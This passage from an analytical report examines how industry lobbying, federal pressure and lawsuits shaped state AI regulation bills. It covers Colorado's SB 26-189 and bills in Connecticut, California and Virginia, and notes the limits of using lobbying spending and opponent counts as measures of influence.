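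National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) suggests, based on this sequence, that the lawsuit partly shaped the narrower approach. The effect can only have been limited, because the working group published its framework 23 days before xAI sued, and that framework already relied on notices, explanations and human review. The suit may have made legislators quicker to pass the bill or less willing to restore the old duties. They also faced a deadline, since the 2024 law would otherwise have taken effect on 30 June.

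Federal pressure began earlier. The president's order of December 2025 singled out the Colorado law as an example of excessive regulation. Weiser had already responded to a draft of that order in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, where he agreed that the law had "much room for improvement" but called the threat to withhold federal money unlawful. He had been asking for changes since June 2024, before the administration took office, so his view cannot have come from the threat. Legislators may have reacted differently.

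Business groups also blamed the 2024 law for driving companies away. The data analysis company Palantir announced in February 2026 that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The law had not taken effect, and moving would not have exempted Palantir from it, but the announcement could have worried legislators.

### Other states

Four bills elsewhere show how differently the same kind of opposition can end.

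| Bill | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Passed over opposition | Became law although CCIA asked the governor for a veto; first duties began on 1 October 2026 |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Cut back and stalled | Senate limited it to employment; lapsed without a final vote in August 2024 |
| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Cut back and stalled | One vote short in the Senate on 30 August 2026; lapsed when the session ended |
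| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Vetoed | Governor rejected it on 24 March 2025 |

An earlier Connecticut bill died in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, saying that states should act together rather than have one go first. Two years later, SB 5 became law over the objections of CCIA and NetChoice. The associations may have won changes before the bill reached the governor, but the failed veto request shows that they could not stop a bill that the legislature and governor were ready to accept.

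AB 2930 never reached Governor Gavin Newsom, though it is sometimes confused with SB 1047, the frontier AI bill he vetoed the same year. Workday had helped to develop AB 2930, but it still did not pass the Senate. AB 1018 came closer, but its amendments did not win enough votes in time. The removal of "quality" and "accessibility", which BSA's Craig Albright had criticised, is a better example of a change won by the associations than the exclusion of spreadsheets, a problem the State Water Board had raised. Even so, the author may have copied Colorado's phrase to make the two states' laws consistent.

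In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin's veto message closely followed the industry's case. He wrote that the bill's rigid framework did not suit a fast-moving industry, that it would burden small firms and start-ups most, that it would cost the state jobs and investment, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy. Six weeks later in Colorado, Ruthie Barko cited the veto as a warning about the effects on a state's AI sector. But Youngkin, a Republican and former private equity executive, could have reached the same view without any letter from the industry. He vetoed the bill even though it already covered only systems that someone specifically intended for consequential decisions, the narrower wording that TechNet recommended to Maryland.

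### Money and numbers

In the first half of 2025, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, and CCIA spent $60,000. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, because California's reports list the bills but don't divide the money among them. The totals leave out what member companies spent on their own lobbyists.

Even an exact figure for what associations spent on one bill would not show how much they influenced it. Associations tend to spend most when a bill they dislike is likely to pass, so they can spend heavily and still lose. In California, the same half-year of lobbying preceded both the enactment of SB 53, which Chamber of Progress opposed, and the postponement of AB 1018. In New York, the venture capital industry's campaign did not stop the legislature from passing the RAISE Act.

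Counting opponents has similar faults. One coalition letter can add eight names, several of which may belong to associations with the same members, and a small start-up group counts as much as Google. The count can also be a poor guide to the outcome. Organisations opposing SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, but the legislature passed the bill. In Colorado's special session, witnesses supporting the rewrite outnumbered all others by 26 to 19, but four days later the rewrite had failed.

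When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with the larger side, the bill's opponents. They had also made his argument for regulating risky uses instead of large models, but he could have found it persuasive regardless of how many opponents made it.
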